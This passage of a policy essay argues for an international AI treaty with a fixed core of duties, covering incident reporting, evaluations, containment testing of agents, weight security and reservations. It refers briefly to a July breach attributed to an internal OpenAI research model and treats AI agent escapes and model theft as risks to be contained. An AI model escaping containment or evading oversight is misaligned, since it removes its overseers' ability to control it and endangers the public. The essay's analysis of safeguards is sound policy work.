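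Governments can report only what they know. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, points out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China has stricter rules but divides oversight among several agencies. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel between the two governments was still not working by mid-November. The treaty would need to require each state to collect reports from its companies, but it could let each state decide which agency receives them.

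Evaluation methods are too immature for one fixed test. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can greatly alter a model's results. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A treaty could require independent evaluators to examine a minimum set of capabilities and let states try additional tests.

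Countries' capacity to test models would still vary. Lee and Hedlin report that the main American federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. Containment tests also have to start before a developer gives an agent tools and a network connection. OpenAI blamed the July breach mainly on an internal-only research model, so a testing duty that began at public release would have come too late.

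Labels on AI-made images and text need less uniformity. A fake video made abroad can mislead voters, but their own government can require the platforms they use to label or remove it. A common technical format would help those platforms recognise labels from other countries. Barrett compares such standards to the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Sweden switched to the right in 1967 to match its neighbours and reduce accidents, without needing anyone to enforce the change.

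Penalties can differ between states and still deter companies to a similar degree. Suppose one state detects half of all violations and fines a company $200 million for each. Another detects only a tenth but imposes fines of $1 billion. In both, a company that breaks the rule faces an expected fine of $100 million. If a treaty fixed all fines at $200 million, the expected fine in the second state would fall to $20 million. But a state that set fines near zero would in practice have opted out of the rule, so the treaty should require penalties large enough that companies don't gain by breaking it. Even then, no company could pay for a global disaster, so liability can supplement limits on dangerous activity but not replace them.

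### One required result, several methods

Several of these rules would require a particular result but leave states some choice over how to reach it. International aviation has long had a language rule of this kind. Barrett explains that pilots on international flights must be proficient in English or in the local language of the countries to which they fly, and air traffic controllers must know both. The arrangement works because controllers everywhere have the same duty. If Spain let its controllers work only in Spanish, a pilot who knew only English and French could not land there safely.

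The same approach could work for securing model weights. One state might rely on specially designed chips, and another on isolated buildings with vetted staff. Assessors could hire the same team of experts to try to steal a model from each. Both states would comply with the treaty if the attacks failed, even if their laws had little in common.

However, it is difficult to prove that a failure is rare. Suppose the treaty requires that a skilled attacker have less than a 1 per cent chance of success. If 20 independent attempts all fail, assessors can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance is below about 14 per cent. They would need 299 failed attempts in a row to show with the same confidence that it was below 1 per cent. Even then, the result would hold only if real attackers were no more skilled than those hired for the test.

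A treaty that specified only the result would therefore allow an unsafe method that merely looked equivalent. The oil tanker rules suggest a partial solution, since compliance improved once they required equipment that inspectors could check. For AI, negotiators could list a few approved methods, such as physically separating test networks from the internet, and let a state use a substitute only after that state had produced evidence that it worked.

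Military rivals may not want to show assessors how they protect their models. But a claim of equivalence that nobody can check is effectively a treaty reservation, so rivals may have to accept a simpler common method that reveals less, even if it costs more.

### A fixed core with optional parts

This sorting suggests a third design, between a fully uniform treaty and one that lets states choose freely. A short core would contain the rules that a single host state could undermine for everyone, and a second part would contain the rest. The core would address the fear that a rival will exploit an exception. The second part would give governments with constitutional problems or few trained staff a way to join.

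This design also makes better use of bargaining time. Negotiators can agree on how to keep a dangerous agent off the internet before they settle whether every country will label images the same way. A government that loses an argument about a liability rule can opt out of that rule instead of staying out of the whole treaty. Because the core is short, other governments and the public would notice if a state tried to remove something from it.

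The table gives illustrative clauses for such a treaty.

| Subject | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Core duties | No party may make a reservation to Part I. |
| Temporary exceptions | A reservation to Part II must name the article, facilities and reason, and lapses after two years. |
| Equivalent methods | A party may use another method to meet Part I once assessors confirm that it achieves the required result. |
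| Entry into force | Reporting duties begin after five ratifications. Limits on training and release begin once every host state named in Annex A has ratified. |
| Benefits | Each benefit goes only to parties that have accepted the related duties and put them into practice. |
| Technical updates | An update to the core annexes binds all parties after 90 days, unless a named host state or a third of the parties object. In that case it binds none. |

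Under general treaty law, a reservation lasts until the state withdraws it. Under this clause, it would expire on a set date unless the state renewed it, and the state would have to defend the renewal before the other parties. A country that needed two years to train evaluators would have time to do so, but if it did nothing and then sought a renewal, it would have to explain its inaction to them.

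Under the entry-into-force clause, the duty to report incidents can start early because reports are useful even when few states send them. Training limits start later because they have to bind rivals at the same time. But any state named in the clause can block the limits by not ratifying. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later, it has not taken effect because nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties.

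A short list reduces this danger. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so would be about 10 per cent for 44 states and 81 per cent for four. Annex A should therefore name only the states whose absence would defeat the limits. Their number would depend on where the largest training runs take place, and the parties would need to add any state that later hosted one.

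Smaller states could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Other countries could also recognise test reports from parties that accepted the evaluation duties. An outside check should come before either benefit, as it does before the discount for qualifying declarations in aircraft finance. The United States and China already have chips and large markets, so their main benefit would be each other's compliance.

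Technical updates need a stricter version of tacit acceptance than the one in shipping, where a state that objects can keep the old rule. If one host kept an old training limit while the others adopted a lower one, the core would no longer be uniform. The clause in the table therefore applies an update to everyone or to no one. Updates also need to be fast, since Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. A host state could block needed changes by objecting, so the treaty might also lower the limits automatically each year unless the parties agreed otherwise.

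### If negotiators weaken the core

Governments can't enter reservations to the core, so they will try to change it before they sign. Barrett says that negotiators had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol to bring countries in, and that it still gave key countries too little reason to participate. The core of an AI treaty could likewise shrink to a promise to exchange information, with all the difficult rules in the optional part.

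Some dilution may be worth accepting to keep every state under a common rule. In the ten-state example, one opt-out raised the joint chance of an escape or theft to 26.9 per cent. If the reluctant state would accept a weaker rule that left each host's risk at 3 per cent instead of 1, the joint chance would be slightly lower, at 26.3 per cent. With each host at 2 per cent, it would fall to 18.3 per cent. Above about 3.1 per cent per host, the other nine would do better to keep the strict rule and let the tenth state stay out.

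Real negotiators would not know these numbers, but they could still compare the two losses. They should weaken a rule for everyone only if the state they want to keep is an important host and the weakened rule would still change its conduct. They could also offer concessions in the optional part first. For instance, they could exempt a government worried about lawsuits from the liability rules if it accepted the containment duty.

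Before the talks, the more willing states could agree on the minimum rules a text must contain for them to call it a core. Containing agents and promptly reporting escapes would be reasonable candidates, since both would have mattered in the OpenAI case and neither requires a state to stop developing AI. Without such a minimum, governments may accept a text that only describes what their companies already do, so that they can announce an agreement.

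### If the United States or China refuses

A more serious objection is that states may refuse, and recent statements support it. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Trump also described safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" as positive, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, which printed his remarks in Czech. Asked what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

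American policy could also contribute to a small core of common rules. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls and outside assessments. The accord is voluntary, but its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reported. The United States thus accepts some common security commitments, at least as political promises among friendly states.

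China was not one of those partners, and the two rivals suspect each other of theft. They would probably find it easier to promise to protect their models from criminals and terrorists than to promise not to spy on each other. That protection promise and the incident channel they have already discussed could be enough for a first core. Training limits would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to give up a possible lead and let the other check that it had done so.

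According to CNA, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so a new Congress could eventually revive the stalled bills on incident reporting. A treaty would still need the Senate's consent and a president willing to ratify it.

If two of the ten hosts refused, a core could still help the others. Suppose each host has a 20 per cent yearly chance of a serious escape or theft without the rule and 1 per cent with it. With no treaty, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is 89 per cent. It falls to 41 per cent if eight hosts join and to 9.6 per cent if all ten do. This reasoning applies to containment and security, where a careful state gains even if its rival is careless, but not to training limits if holding back lets the rival win a race.

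States that joined could also put pressure on companies based in states that refused. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. A company would then have a commercial reason to comply even if its own government had not joined. But if the conditions covered only the products it sold, they would not apply to its unreleased models. To cover systems like the one behind the July breach, the importing states would have to ask how the company contained its agents in its own laboratories, and the company's home government could forbid it to answer.
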